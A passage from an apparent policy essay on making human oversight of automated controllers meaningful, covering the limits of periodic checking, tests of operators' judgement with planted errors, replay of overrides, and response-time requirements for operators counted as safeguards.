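steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.5$, this gives 13 steps. Now take a controller that makes 100 decisions a second and a person who needs 10 seconds for each check. The stretch must last at least 1,000 steps, and if $\tau = 0.99$, the machine can make no more than about one error in 100,000 steps. This is stricter than many control loops need, because feedback corrects small errors, but it shows how quickly periodic checking becomes impossible with a less reliable machine.

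The rule could also require tests of the operators' judgement. Testers would plant errors in ordinary work, then count the errors operators catch and the right decisions they wrongly override. Suppose the machine is right 99% of the time and operators catch 75% of its errors. By the break-even rule, they can wrongly override at most about 0.76% of its right decisions. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 400 right decisions with no wrong overrides. For a machine that is right 99.9% of the time, it would take about 4,000. Planted errors must also be rare, or operators will be more alert than usual. Anthropic's planted commands show that a company can run such a test.

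Companies could find out whether real interventions help by recording every override and replaying the situation in a simulator without the intervention. The Senate draft would create a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply cases for these replays. If the interventions did more harm than good, the company would have to change or remove the operator's job.

Langer and colleagues warn that tests of this kind need time and expertise, that the results may not carry over to other settings, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes. Fairness is especially hard to test because people disagree about what a fair decision is. One solution they mention is to start with a checklist and add experiments if the results aren't clear enough. That order makes sense for office decisions, but for a fast loop, regulators should measure response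 times first, because this is fairly easy and an operator who can't respond in time needs no further testing. A company whose operators fail that test shouldn't be able to count them as a safeguard, or blame them after an accident for acting too late.
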